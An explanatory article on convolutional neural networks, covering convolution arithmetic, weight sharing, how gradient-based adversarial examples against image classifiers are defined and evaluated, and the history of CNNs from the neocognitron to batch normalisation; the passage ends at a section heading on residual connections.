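# Convolutional neural networks for images, video, text and time series, and their exposure to adversarial inputs

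## What the network computes and what an adversarial input is

A convolutional neural network (CNN) is a neural network that applies small learned filters at every position of its input. Engineers use CNNs on photographs, video, sentences, sound and sensor readings, all data in which the order of the numbers carries meaning. Li, Adeli and colleagues (2025), in the Stanford lecture *Image Classification with CNNs*, say that CNNs dominated computer vision from roughly 2012 to 2020, after which transformers, a different design, took over.

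Since 2013, researchers have known that a change too small for a person to notice can make a convolutional image classifier give a wrong answer. An input deliberately altered in this way is called an adversarial example. The attacker chooses the alteration to cause an error, usually by computing it from the same kind of derivatives used to train the network.

### Sliding a kernel over an image

A computer stores a picture as an array of numbers. A small colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers, because each pixel has one value for each of three channels, red, green and blue. Dumoulin and Visin (2016), in *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning*, point out that a stereo sound clip has the same structure, with an ordered time axis and a channel axis for left and right. An ordinary fully connected layer discards this structure by flattening the array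 into a list of 3,072 numbers. Each output has its own weight for every number on the list, so the layer treats two neighbouring pixels as no more closely related than two pixels in opposite corners.

A convolutional layer preserves the grid arrangement of its input. Its weights sit in a kernel (or filter), a small array that is often 3 × 3. The computer lays the kernel over the top left corner of the image, multiplies each weight by the value of the pixel beneath it, adds up the products and a learned bias, and records the result. It then moves the kernel along and repeats the calculation. The array of results is that kernel's feature map. This operation is strictly called cross-correlation, and a true convolution would flip the kernel first, but the two are interchangeable here because the network learns the weights.

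As an example, a 5 × 5 greyscale image has a vertical edge, with dark pixels (0) in the two left columns and bright pixels (1) in the other three. A 3 × 3 kernel has −1 down its left column and 1 down its right, and the bias is zero.

```
image          kernel        feature map
0 0 1 1 1      -1  0  1      3  3  0
0 0 1 1 1      -1  0  1      3  3  0
0 0 1 1 1      -1  0  1      3  3  0
0 0 1 1 1
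0 0 1 1 1
```

At the first position the kernel covers columns one to three. Each row contributes (−1 × 0) + (0 × 0) + (1 × 1) = 1, and the three rows add up to 3. One step to the right, the pixels in each row are 0, 1, 1, so the sum is again 3. At the last position every pixel is 1, so the left and right columns cancel and the result is 0. The feature map is therefore large where brightness rises from left to right and zero where the image is flat. A horizontal edge would give zeros throughout, because every row would be constant. An edge from bright to dark, left to right, would give −3.

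On a colour image, the kernel also spans the three colour channels, so a 3 × 3 kernel has 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 weights. It still produces one number per position. A layer has many kernels, each of which produces its own feature map. The stacked maps form the next layer's input, with one channel per kernel.

Between convolutions, the network applies an activation function, most often ReLU, which course notes from TU Delft (2022) give as max(0, x). ReLU keeps positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, so the −3 from the bright-to-dark edge would become 0. The network needs a nonlinear step like this because a linear function of a linear function is still linear. Without one, a hundred stacked convolutions could compute nothing that a single linear layer couldn't.

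Two settings control where the kernel goes. Stride is the distance between consecutive positions, and padding is a border of zeros around the input. For an input of side i, a kernel of side k, padding p and stride s, Dumoulin and Visin derive the side of the output by counting the places where the kernel fits:

o = ⌊(i + 2p − k) / s⌋ + 1

The half-brackets mean rounding down. In the example above, (5 + 0 − 3) / 1 + 1 = 3. One ring of zeros around the image would keep the output at 5 × 5. With that padding and a stride of 2, the output is 3 × 3. A 6 × 6 image under the same settings also gives 3 × 3 because of the rounding. The kernel never reaches the last row and column of the padded array, which here hold only added zeros. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives an example of why padding is useful. Ten unpadded layers of 5 × 5 kernels shrink a 240 × 240 image to 200 × 200, which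 removes about 30% of it, all from the borders.

### What sharing the weights saves

Suppose a layer applies sixteen 3 × 3 kernels to a 32 × 32 × 3 image, with one pixel of padding on each side. Each kernel has 27 weights and a bias, so the layer has 16 × 28 = 448 parameters. It produces 32 × 32 × 16 = 16,384 numbers. A fully connected layer with the same input and output sizes needs 3,073 × 16,384, or about 50.3 million, parameters, by the formula (N_in + 1) × N_out from UC San Diego lecture slides.

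That gap has two causes. If each of the 16,384 outputs had a separate kernel for its own small patch, the layer would have 458,752 parameters, so looking only at neighbours reduces the count by a factor of about 110. Using the same kernel at all 1,024 positions reduces it by a further factor of 1,024. Sharing the kernel saves memory and makes learning easier, but it does not reduce the number of multiplications. In an example from Li and colleagues, a layer of ten 5 × 5 kernels on an image of this size has only 760 parameters but needs 768,000 multiply-add operations.

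Weight sharing also makes the response move with the input, a property called translation equivariance. In the worked example, moving the edge one pixel to the right changes each row of the image to 0 0 0 1 1 and each row of the feature map from 3 3 0 to 0 3 3. The response moves one pixel too, because the same weights meet the same pixel values one place further along. Weiler, in *Convolutional networks & translation equivariance*, shows that, conversely, any linear layer with this property must share its weights.

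In practice, translation equivariance holds much less strictly than textbooks suggest. McGreivy and Hakim (2022) point out in *Convolutional layers are equivariant to discrete shifts but not continuous translations* that it holds only for shifts by whole pixels, so it isn't guaranteed when an object moves by half a pixel. According to *On Translation Invariance in CNNs* (2020), networks can also exploit boundary effects to work out where something is in an image, even far from the edge.

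Pooling, which shrinks feature maps, also weakens shift equivariance. Max pooling slides a window over the map, usually 2 × 2 with a stride of 2, and keeps the largest value in each window; average pooling keeps the mean. Neither has learned parameters. Dumoulin and Visin say that pooling makes the output invariant to small shifts. Max pooling often does, since a strong response that moves within its window gives the same maximum. But it is not exactly equivariant, as Kainz shows with a toy signal in *Deep Learning*, a lecture course at Imperial College London. The signal 0 0 1 1 0 0, pooled in pairs, gives 0 1 0. When the signal is shifted one place to the right, the pairs are (0,0), (0,1) and (1,0), which give 0 1 1 rather than a shifted copy of the first output.

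Designers shrink the feature maps to enlarge the receptive field, the part of the original input that can affect a given unit. One layer of k × k kernels gives each unit a k × k receptive field, and every further layer adds k − 1 pixels to its width and height, so L layers reach 1 + L(k − 1) pixels. With 3 × 3 kernels, the width grows from 3 to 5 to 7, and covering an image 224 pixels wide would take 112 layers. After the map is halved once, each 3 × 3 layer adds four input pixels to the width and height instead of two.

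Kernels at different depths detect different features. Li and colleagues show that those in the first layer of AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, detect oriented edges and pairs of opposing colours. Deeper layers tend to respond to larger structures, such as eyes or letters. The network learns these detectors during training, without anyone writing them by hand.

### Scores, loss and two gradients

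At the end of the network a last layer, usually fully connected, produces one number per class. These raw scores are the logits, here written z. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

p_j = exp(z_j) / Σ_k exp(z_k)

With logits of 2 for cat, 1 for dog and 0 for truck, the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Adding 10 to all three logits leaves the probabilities unchanged, because they depend only on the differences between logits.

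Training needs a single number for how wrong the network is. For classifiers this is normally the cross-entropy loss, L = −log p_y, where p_y is the probability the network gives to the correct class y. If the picture is a cat, the loss is −log 0.67 ≈ 0.41; if it is a truck, the loss is about 2.41. The derivative of the loss with respect to each logit is the probability given to that class, minus 1 for the correct class. For the cat picture the derivatives are −0.33, 0.24 and 0.09, so raising the cat logit lowers the loss and raising either of the others increases it.

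Gradient descent repeatedly computes how the loss would respond to a tiny change in each weight w, then moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss: w ← w − η ∂L/∂w, where the learning rate η sets the size of the step. Dive into Deep Learning's *Convolutions for Images* demonstrates this with an edge detector that has just two weights, 1 and −1. The training data were one 6 × 8 image and the feature map that this detector produces from it. In one run, ten steps from random weights at a learning rate of 0.03 reduced the squared error to 0.27 and gave weights of 1.04 and −0.93.

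Backpropagation computes the derivatives in a deep network by applying the chain rule layer by layer from the loss back towards the input. The attack uses the derivatives with respect to the pixels, and the worked example shows how these differ from the derivatives with respect to the weights. The top left number in its feature map is a sum of weights times pixels. The derivative of that sum with respect to a weight is the pixel it multiplies, and the derivative with respect to a pixel is the weight. The gradient with respect to the weights is therefore the image patch (0 0 1 in each row), and the gradient with respect to the pixels is the kernel (−1 0 1 in each row).

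Training uses the first, and an attacker can use the second. To lower the unit's value from 3, the attacker brightens the three pixels in the left column by a small amount ε and darkens the three in the right column by ε. The value falls by 6ε, and no other change of at most ε per pixel lowers it by more.

The backward pass through a network computes gradients with respect to both the weights and the input of each layer. Dumoulin and Visin write a convolution as a matrix C, mostly zeros. For a 3 × 3 kernel on a 4 × 4 image, C turns 16 pixel values into 4 outputs, and in the backward pass its transpose turns 4 error values into 16, one for each pixel. Training needs this backward step in the deeper layers, because the gradient with respect to a layer's input is used to adjust the weights of the layer before it. Training doesn't need the step at the first layer, because it doesn't change the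 image. An attacker performs it there as well to get the gradient with respect to the pixels.

Li and colleagues stress in their recap of backpropagation that the gradient of the loss with respect to an image has the same shape as the image. For a 32 × 32 colour picture, it is 3,072 numbers, each giving the rate at which the loss changes as one pixel value increases. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and uses these numbers to change the pixels so that the loss rises, whereas training changes the weights to lower the loss on fixed images. The simplest attack uses only the sign of each number. Stanford's *CS231n Convolutional Neural Networks for Visual Recognition* notes describe the whole network as a single differentiable function from raw pixels to class scores. The network needs to be differentiable to learn, so a designer can't simply remove that property.

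### Adversarial examples and their budgets

Let C(x) be the class that the network assigns to an image x, and let y be the true label. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) distinguishes untargeted from targeted attacks. An untargeted attack succeeds if the network assigns any wrong class, so that C(x_adv) ≠ y. A targeted attack succeeds only if C(x_adv) = y*, where y* is a class the attacker chose beforehand. With ten classes, nine outcomes count as success for an untargeted attack and only one for a targeted attack. *Impact of Low-bitwidth Quantization on the Adversarial Robustness for Embedded Neural Networks* (2019) therefore remarks that robustness against untargeted attacks is the stronger claim for a defence.

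These formulas omit the condition that the true label must stay the same. Without it, an attacker could succeed by replacing a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog. Having people check every altered image would be slow, so researchers nearly always set a perturbation budget ε instead, which is an upper limit on the distance between the clean input and the altered one. They assume that if the limit is small enough, the true label can't have changed.

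Distance needs a definition, and two are in common use. Write δ for the change, with one entry per pixel value.

- The ℓ∞ norm is the largest single entry, max |δ_i|. A budget in this norm lets the attacker change every value in the image, each by no more than ε.
- The ℓ2 norm is the ordinary Euclidean length, √(Σ δ_i²). It allows a big change in a few places or a slight change in many.

The ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms can rank the same pair of changes in opposite orders. Changing one value of a 32 × 32 colour image from 0 to 1 gives a norm of 1 under both. Changing all 3,072 values by 0.031 gives an ℓ∞ norm of only 0.031 but an ℓ2 norm of about 1.7. A result for one norm therefore doesn't carry over to the other.

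The most familiar budget for small colour images is ε = 8/255 (about 0.031) in the ℓ∞ norm. Image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, which software then divides by 255, so this budget lets an attacker raise or lower each stored value by up to 8. A value of 120 can become anything from 112 to 128. In the worked example, a perturbation of this size would lower the unit's value from 3 to about 2.81. That is a small change, but the unit depends on only nine pixels, and an attacker of a real network can alter thousands.

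Neither norm models human eyesight well. Nobody would notice if a photograph were shifted sideways by one pixel, but the shift changes the values along any sharp edge by far more than eight levels. Norm budgets are popular because they are precise and easy to check, and small ones keep the picture recognisable, but they leave out many changes that a real attacker would use.

### What the attacker knows, and how researchers keep score

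A budget describes what the attacker may do, and a full threat model also includes the attacker's goals and knowledge. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) argues that a proposed defence needs a threat model to be complete and scientifically testable. If its designers don't state which attacks it should withstand, either no experiment can prove them wrong or any experiment can.

Researchers usually class attacks as white-box or black-box, depending on what the attacker knows about the network. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full access, which *Optimizing Information Loss Towards Robust Neural Networks* (2020) lists as the network's inputs, outputs, gradients, activations and weights. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit inputs and see the outputs, or has no access and must prepare the attack on another model, a case some authors call no-box. Other attacks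 fall between the two. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) lists what a defender might try to withhold: the architecture, weights, training algorithm, training data, random choices made at test time, and query access. The paper accepts keeping the weights secret, but argues that any convincing threat model must at least reveal the architecture and training algorithm and allow queries.

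Research concentrates on the white-box case, in which the attacker has a copy of the weights, although few real attackers do. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) gives the standard justification, which is that white-box access permits the strongest attacks and so the most accurate measurement, and that a system that depends on secrecy becomes vulnerable once the secret gets out. This seems right for measuring a defence, but white-box results are a poorer guide to how much danger a particular deployed system is in.

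Two percentages summarise a classifier's performance. Clean accuracy is the share of test images that it classifies correctly with no attack. Robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly when an attacker with a stated method and budget has altered each one. If a network classifies 950 of 1,000 images correctly, and still classifies 500 of those correctly under attack, its clean accuracy is 95% and its robust accuracy is 50%. Robust accuracy is always measured against a particular attack. A better attack can only find more failures, so the measured figure is an upper limit on the true one, and a weak attack overstates the network's robustness. Figures from different set-ups are not comparable. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, warns that success rates from different threat models or different goals measure different risks.

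All of this concerns a trained network with fixed weights, where the attacker can change only the input. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the official taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, covers a wider field, which it divides into evasion, poisoning and privacy attacks. Adversarial examples are evasion attacks. Poisoning, where someone tampers with the training data to produce a flawed model, is a separate subject with its own defences.

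Most of the measurements come from three collections of labelled images. MNIST has 70,000 greyscale pictures of handwritten digits, each 28 × 28 pixels. LeNet-5, an early convolutional network, became known for its results on MNIST. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour photographs, each 32 × 32 pixels, in ten classes that include cats, trucks and aeroplanes. The version of ImageNet that researchers normally use has about 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 categories, many as narrow as a single breed of dog.

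## Early convolutional networks, 1969–1998

The convolutional design began as a model of animal vision. In the 1950s and 1960s the physiologists David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded the activity of single nerve cells in the visual cortex of cats. They found simple cells, which fire most for a straight edge at a particular angle and place, and complex cells, which also respond most to edges at a particular angle but keep firing when the edge moves a little. They proposed a hierarchy in which simple cells feed complex cells, which feed cells that respond to more complicated shapes over larger areas.

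Kunihiko Fukushima, an engineer at the Japanese broadcaster NHK, built artificial networks on this plan. In 1969 he described a layered feature detector that used shared weights and the activation function now called ReLU. It did not learn its weights. His 1975 cognitron did, but it treated the same pattern in two positions as two different patterns.

### The neocognitron

Fukushima (1980), in *Neocognitron*, combined shared weights, learning and tolerance of shifts in one network, which alternates S-layers and C-layers. The S-layers, modelled on simple cells, detect features. Each S-layer has 24 planes of cells with shared weights, later called feature maps. The C-layers, modelled on complex cells, tolerate shifts. A C-cell takes its input from a small patch of one S-plane and responds strongly if at least one S-cell in the patch does. When the feature moves slightly, a neighbouring S-cell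 responds instead and the C-cell's output barely changes.

Three pairs of these layers follow a 16 × 16 input. The planes shrink from 16 × 16 cells in the first S-layer to a single cell in the last C-layer, where the receptive field covers the whole input. Fukushima explains the process with the letter A. Cells in the first S-layer detect its peak and the two junctions where the crossbar meets the sides. A cell in the second S-layer responds when these three features appear in roughly the right arrangement, and stops responding if one of them moves too far. Each stage allows a little more movement, so the network can recognize a bent or stretched A while remaining sensitive to how its parts fit together.

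The neocognitron learns without labels. For each pattern, the procedure compares S-cells that cover the same small area but belong to different planes, and picks the most active one. If a plane has several winners, only the strongest counts. Each excitatory weight a of the winning cell then grows by

Δa = q · c · u

where u is the activity of the input cell on that connection, c is a fixed factor that falls with distance from the centre of the patch, and q sets the speed of learning. Every other cell in the plane gets the same increase, which keeps the weights shared. The competition pushes different planes towards different features. The weights into the C-cells never change.

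Fukushima admitted that nobody knew whether real nerve cells keep their connections matched in this way. He pointed to experiments in which the nerves connecting the eye to the brain in fish and amphibians grew back in an orderly pattern. He later told Asian Scientist that this regrowth had given him the idea (*The Maverick Who Gave Machines The Gift Of Sight*).

In a computer simulation, Fukushima showed the network the digits 0 to 4 twenty times each, at random positions. Each digit ended up with its own cell in the last layer, which responded to that digit wherever it appeared and despite small distortions. The network could learn all ten digits only with carefully tuned parameters and a skilful choice of how to present the patterns. Fukushima suspected that 24 planes per layer were too few, but his computer didn't have the memory for more. He showed examples of distorted digits that the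 network recognised, but gave no error rate on a separate set of handwriting.

The learning rule also has a basic limitation, because it increases a weight based on its cell's activity, whether or not the change helps the network give the right answer.

### Backpropagation and speech

Backpropagation, which David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised in 1986, computes how the final error changes with each weight. Shared weights require only a small addition to the method. In *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition*, LeCun, Bottou and colleagues (1998) first compute a derivative for each connection as if no weights were shared, then add the derivatives of all the connections that use the same weight. In the edge-detector example above, each kernel weight acts at nine positions, so its derivative is a sum of nine terms.

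Speech researchers applied convolution to learned patterns in time before image researchers trained two-dimensional kernels by backpropagation. In 1987, Homma, Atlas and Marks, in *An Artificial Neural Network for Spatio-Temporal Bipolar Patterns*, replaced each weight of an artificial neuron with a short function of time, or filter, and each multiplication with a convolution. They calculated the filters directly from stored patterns, without backpropagation. They tested this on 30 synthetic phonemes, the units of sound that make up words, encoded as +1 or −1 in each of 100 frequency bands. The better of two versions found all 32 phonemes in a test sequence, and still found them, with one false alarm, after about a fifth of the values were randomly flipped. The test reused the synthetic phonemes that defined the filters, so it is weak evidence about real speech.

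The time-delay network in *Phoneme Recognition Using Time-Delay Neural Networks* (Waibel, Hanazawa and colleagues, 1989) distinguishes the consonants B, D and G in recorded speech. Its input covers 150 milliseconds of sound, divided into 15 time steps with 16 frequency values each. Eight kernels, each three steps long, slide along the time axis and produce 13 outputs apiece. Three more kernels, each five steps long, slide over those outputs and produce a row of nine outputs for each consonant. The network then adds up the evidence in each row. The kernels in the two layers have only 384 and 120 weights, not counting biases. A consonant that comes slightly early or late produces the same responses at a different point in the row, so the recordings don't have to be aligned exactly.

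The network correctly identified 98.5% of 1,946 test sounds from three speakers. The best hidden Markov model, a statistical model then popular in speech recognition, identified 93.7%. The network made about a quarter as many errors, but Waibel and colleagues built both systems, and the task included only three consonants and speakers who were also in the training data. Training on about 800 sounds took several days on a four-processor supercomputer.

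### Image networks and the question of priority

In 1988, Wei Zhang and colleagues trained the kernels of a neocognitron by backpropagation to recognise letters. That same year, John Denker and colleagues at Bell Labs built a handwritten postcode reader with 18 hand-designed kernels, using backpropagation only for the fully connected layers that followed. Yann LeCun joined the laboratory that October, and in 1989 his group reported networks that learned their kernels too.

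One of the group's 1989 experiments compared five networks on small digits drawn with a computer mouse, using 320 images for training and 160 for testing. All five learned the training images perfectly, but their accuracy on the test images varied widely.

| Network | Independent parameters | Test images correct |
|---|---:|---:|
| No hidden layer | 2,570 | 80.0% |
| One fully connected hidden layer | 3,214 | 87.0% |
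| Two local layers, no sharing | 1,226 | 88.5% |
| One shared layer, one local layer | 1,132 | 94.0% |
| Two shared layers | 1,060 | 98.4% |

Local connections alone barely improved on the fully connected network, while sharing the weights cut the error rate from 11.5% to 1.6%. The data favoured sharing, because each drawing appeared in four horizontal positions, but the group soon got good results on digits from real envelopes too. It trained a network with 9,760 parameters on 7,291 of these digits in three days on a workstation. A successor, LeNet-1, had an error rate of 1% on postal digits when it could reject about 9% of them as too uncertain.

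Priority depends on the part of the design. Fukushima has the strongest claim to the architecture, having used shared weights in 1969 and alternating detection and shift-tolerant layers in 1980. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams trained shared weights by backpropagation in 1986, in a small example network that told a T from a C at any position. Many histories instead credit the time-delay network as the first to do this. Waibel, Hanazawa and colleagues (1987) described that network in an internal report in October, under the title they later used for the journal paper. Hinton was also one of Waibel's co-authors. Zhang's group trained two-dimensional kernels this way before LeCun's group, which turned the method into a practical system for reading handwriting. LeCun and colleagues cite both Fukushima and Rumelhart for shared weights, and class time-delay networks as convolutional networks with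 a single time dimension.

### LeNet-5 and the cheque reader

LeNet-5, which LeCun and colleagues described in full in 1998, takes a 32 × 32 greyscale image, although the digits are at most 20 × 20 pixels. The wide margin lets the end of a stroke fall in the centre of a high-level unit's receptive field.

| Layer | Operation | Output | Trainable parameters |
|---|---|---|---:|
| C1 | 5 × 5 convolution | 6 maps, 28 × 28 | 156 |
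| S2 | 2 × 2 averaging | 6 maps, 14 × 14 | 12 |
| C3 | 5 × 5 convolution | 16 maps, 10 × 10 | 1,516 |
| S4 | 2 × 2 averaging | 16 maps, 5 × 5 | 32 |
| C5 | 5 × 5 convolution | 120 maps, 1 × 1 | 48,120 |
| F6 | fully connected | 84 values | 10,164 |
| Output | distance to 10 patterns | 10 values | none (840 values set by hand) |

C1 has six kernels, each with 25 weights and a bias, for a total of 6 × 26 = 156 parameters. S2 applies average pooling, then multiplies each average by a learned coefficient, adds a learned bias and applies an S-shaped activation function. The coefficient and bias give S2 two parameters per map.

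C3's connections are less regular. Six of its maps each take input from three S2 maps, nine from four and one from all six, which gives 6 × 76 + 9 × 101 + 151 = 1,516 parameters. LeCun and colleagues left out the other connections mainly to force the maps to learn different features, and partly to save computation. C5's kernels are as large as the maps they cover, so C5 acts as a fully connected layer on an image of this size.

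In the output layer, each digit has a target pattern of 84 values, all +1 or −1, which form a stylised 7 × 12 drawing of the digit. The layer sums the squared differences between the F6 values and each target, and the network predicts the digit with the smallest total. Later classifiers use logits and softmax instead.

The network has exactly 60,000 trainable parameters. C1 and C3 have less than 3% of them but account for about 80% of the connections, because each weight is reused at hundreds of positions in C1 and at 100 in C3. The paper's total of 345,308 connections appears to contain an error. It includes 156,000 for C3, but 1,516 parameters at 100 positions make 151,600, which would reduce the total to 340,908.

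LeNet-5 misclassified 0.95% of the 10,000 MNIST test images after training on the 60,000 training images. Adding 540,000 randomly shifted, scaled, squeezed and slanted copies to the training data lowered the error to 0.8%. LeCun and colleagues also trained a version on digits in which each pixel had a 10% chance of being inverted, and showed it classifying very noisy characters correctly. Random noise is a much milder test than a perturbation computed from the network's gradient.

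The commercial cheque-reading system first looks for areas that might contain the amount, then proposes many ways of cutting each area into characters. LeNet-5 scores every piece against 95 character classes and a "rubbish" class for pieces that are not valid characters. The system uses a grammar of valid amounts to remove impossible readings, then either picks the remaining reading with the best total score or sends the cheque to a person.

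Banks considered such a machine worthwhile if it could read half of all cheques with less than 1% error. On 646 machine-printed business cheques, the system read 82% correctly, got 1% wrong and rejected 17%. Its predecessor had read 68% correctly with the same error rate. LeCun and colleagues credit the improvement to a larger network, more training data, better use of the grammar and easier tuning. NCR installed the system in American banks from June 1996. It read millions of cheques a month according to the paper's introduction, but millions a day according to the abstract and the section on the system.

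### Why the approach stayed marginal until about 2010

Despite this success, most computer vision researchers did not take up convolutional networks for another decade. On digits, the networks had only a small advantage over rival methods. The main competitor was the support vector machine (SVM), which separates two classes with the widest possible margin. Standard SVMs had MNIST error rates of 1.1% to 1.4%, and a modified version matched LeNet-5's 0.8%.

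LeCun and colleagues found this remarkable because the standard SVM has no built-in knowledge of images. It would do equally well if someone scrambled the pixels of every image in the same way. Its drawback was that it needed about 14 million multiply-add operations per digit, but a variant with an error of 1.1% needed only about 60% more operations than LeNet-5. For photographs, researchers could combine an SVM with hand-designed features.

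Convolutional networks needed more data and computing power to outperform other methods. LeCun and colleagues say that in 1989 a network as complex as LeNet-5 would have taken several weeks to train and needed more data than they had. By 1998, training took two to three days on a 200 MHz processor. Photographs are much larger than LeNet-5's input: an image 224 pixels wide has 49 times as many pixels. ImageNet, which did not exist before 2009, also has about 22 times as many training images as MNIST. Training the same network on ImageNet, with the same processor and number of passes, would therefore have taken over 1,000 times the work, or roughly six to nine years. In practice, the network would also have had to be much larger to learn 1,000 categories.

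Graphics processing units (GPUs), chips built to draw computer game graphics, solved much of the computing problem. They perform the same arithmetic on many numbers at once, which suits convolution because the result at one position doesn't depend on the result at another. In 2004, Kyoung-Su Oh and Keechul Jung ran an ordinary neural network about 20 times faster on a GPU than on a conventional processor. In 2006, Kumar Chellapilla and colleagues ran a convolutional network about four times faster on a GPU. By 2011, Dan Cireșan and colleagues had reached speed-ups of 10 to 60 times.

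An earlier result from Cireșan's group suggests how much a lack of computing power alone had limited neural networks. In 2010 the group used a GPU and ordinary backpropagation to train a large, fully connected network on distorted MNIST digits, and reached an error of 0.35%. The best fully connected network that LeCun and colleagues had trained on distorted digits in 1998 had an error of 2.45%. In 2012 AlexNet combined GPU training with a convolutional design and the much larger ImageNet collection.

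## Deep networks for images, 2012–2026

From 2010, a yearly contest tested image classifiers on 1,000 ImageNet categories. It ranked entries by top-5 error, the share of test images whose correct label is not among the five classes the system rates most probable. Top-1 error is stricter because it considers only the system's first guess. In 2012 AlexNet, a convolutional network, won with a top-5 error of 15.3%. The runner-up, which combined hand-designed features with conventional classifiers, had an error of 26.2%.

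### AlexNet

AlexNet follows the plan of LeNet-5 on a much larger scale. It has five convolutional layers, three fully connected layers and 60 million parameters, a thousand times as many as LeNet-5. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, list ReLU first among the features that made this possible. Earlier networks mostly used S-shaped activation functions such as tanh, which flatten out for large inputs. Backpropagation multiplies by the function's derivative, which is nearly zero where the curve is flat, so the weights below hardly change. ReLU has a derivative of 1 for every positive input. On CIFAR-10, a four-layer network with ReLU reached a training error of 25% six times faster than the same network with tanh.

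The network was too big for the 3 gigabytes of memory on one GPU, so Krizhevsky and colleagues split the kernels evenly between two GPUs, which exchanged data only at certain layers. Training took five to six days and about 90 passes through 1.2 million images.

With 60 million parameters, the network could partly memorise its training images. Krizhevsky and colleagues countered this by training on random 224 × 224 crops of 256 × 256 images and on their mirror images, and by slightly varying the colours. They also used dropout, which sets each hidden unit's output to zero with probability one half at every training step, so that no unit can depend on the presence of any particular other unit. At test time all the units are active and the network halves their outputs to compensate. AlexNet used dropout in its first two fully connected layers, where most of the parameters are, and this about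 doubled the number of training steps it needed.

The winning 15.3% error came from averaging the predictions of seven networks. A single AlexNet had an error of 18.2%, and averaging five reduced it to 16.4%. Adding two more networks that had first trained on the full ImageNet collection of 15 million images reduced it to 15.3%. Even the single network's error was 8 points lower than the runner-up's.

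### Small kernels and parallel kernels

Removing any of AlexNet's middle convolutional layers raised its top-1 error by about 2 points, which suggested that more layers might help. The obstacle was that a deep stack of large kernels, like the 11 × 11 kernels in AlexNet's first layer, needs a great many weights.

Simonyan and Zisserman (2014), in *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition*, used 3 × 3 kernels almost everywhere. Their networks are called VGG after their research group at Oxford. Small kernels are enough because receptive fields grow with depth. Two 3 × 3 layers cover a 5 × 5 area with 18 weights for each pair of input and output channels, while a single 5 × 5 kernel uses 25. Three such layers cover 7 × 7 with 27 weights instead of 49. The stack also applies ReLU after each layer, so it can compute functions that a single convolution can't.

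Simonyan and Zisserman compared stacked small filters with single larger ones by replacing each of the five pairs of 3 × 3 layers in a 13-layer network with one 5 × 5 layer. The top-1 error rose by 7 points. If the layer widths stayed the same, the shallower network had about 10.9 million convolutional weights, compared with 9.4 million in the deeper one, so a lack of parameters does not explain its higher error.

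Going from 11 to 16 layers cut the top-5 error on ImageNet's validation images from 10.4% to 8.8%, but 19 layers brought no clear further gain. Because the deeper networks were hard to train, Simonyan and Zisserman first trained the 11-layer network, then copied some of its layers into the deeper ones as a starting point. They later found that choosing the random starting weights better made this unnecessary. The 16-layer network has 138 million parameters, nearly 103 million of them in the first fully connected layer, which connects 7 × 7 × 512 values to 4,096 units.

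VGG came second in the 2014 contest, with an error of 7.3%. GoogLeNet, which Szegedy, Liu and colleagues (2014) describe in *Going Deeper with Convolutions*, won with 6.7%. It addresses a different problem, that the useful features in a photograph vary in size. Its building block, the Inception module, applies 1 × 1, 3 × 3 and 5 × 5 kernels and a pooling branch to the same input in parallel, then stacks the resulting feature maps.

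Applying 5 × 5 kernels directly requires many weights, because each kernel spans every input channel. GoogLeNet therefore first reduces the number of channels with 1 × 1 kernels, which compute a weighted sum of the channels at one position and ignore neighbouring pixels. The first module has 192 input channels, and its 5 × 5 branch produces 32. A direct convolution would need 25 × 192 × 32 = 153,600 weights. GoogLeNet uses 3,072 weights to reduce the 192 channels to 16 and 12,800 to apply the 5 × 5 kernels to those, for a total of 15,872, or about a tenth as many.

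The network also averages each feature map to one number before its classifier, which avoids VGG's very large fully connected layer. Szegedy and colleagues claim it has 12 times fewer parameters than AlexNet, but the layers in their table add up to about 6.8 million, which is closer to nine times fewer. They derived the module from a theory about sparse networks but admit that its success may have little to do with that theory.

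### Batch normalisation

Every weight update in an early layer changes the inputs of all the later layers. In a deep network small changes can grow from layer to layer, which forces the designer to use a low learning rate. Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, responded by rescaling the values inside the network at every step. Training already processes images in small groups, called mini-batches. For each feature map, batch normalisation takes the mean μ and the variance σ² of all its values in the mini-batch, and replaces each value x with

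x̂ = (x − μ) / √(σ² + c), y = γx̂ + β

where c is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The normalised values x̂ have a mean of 0 and a variance of about 1. The network learns the scale γ and the shift β, so it can restore the original values if those work better. With 32 images and a 28 × 28 feature map, μ and σ² summarise 32 × 28 × 28 = 25,088 numbers. The whole map shares one γ and one β, so every position still gets the same treatment.

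With batch normalisation, multiplying all of a layer's weights by 10 barely changes its output, since the mean and standard deviation also grow tenfold. The gradient with respect to those weights shrinks tenfold, which keeps large weights from growing out of control. Ioffe and Szegedy demonstrated the benefit on a version of GoogLeNet. The original took 31 million training steps to reach a top-1 accuracy of 72.2%, and a fivefold increase in the learning rate made its weights overflow. Adding batch normalisation alone cut the number of steps to 13.3 million. With the higher learning rate and several other changes, including the removal of dropout, it took 2.1 million, so the often-quoted 14-fold speed-up comes from all these changes together.

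Ioffe and Szegedy's explanation for the improvement, that normalisation makes the distributions of layer inputs more stable, has not held up well. In 2018 Shibani Santurkar and colleagues made the distributions unstable by adding shifting random noise after the normalisation layers, and the network still trained about as fast as without the noise. They argued that normalisation makes the loss change more smoothly as the weights change, so that larger steps are safe.

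Batch normalization makes the output for an image during training depend on the other images in its mini-batch. *Normalization Propagation* (2016) points out that the batch estimates can be unrepresentative, especially early in training, and that the method fails for a batch of one. In a fully connected layer, the mean of a single value is the value itself, so x̂ is always zero. At test time the network instead uses fixed averages from the training data, so the operation becomes a linear function of the input.

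### Residual connections

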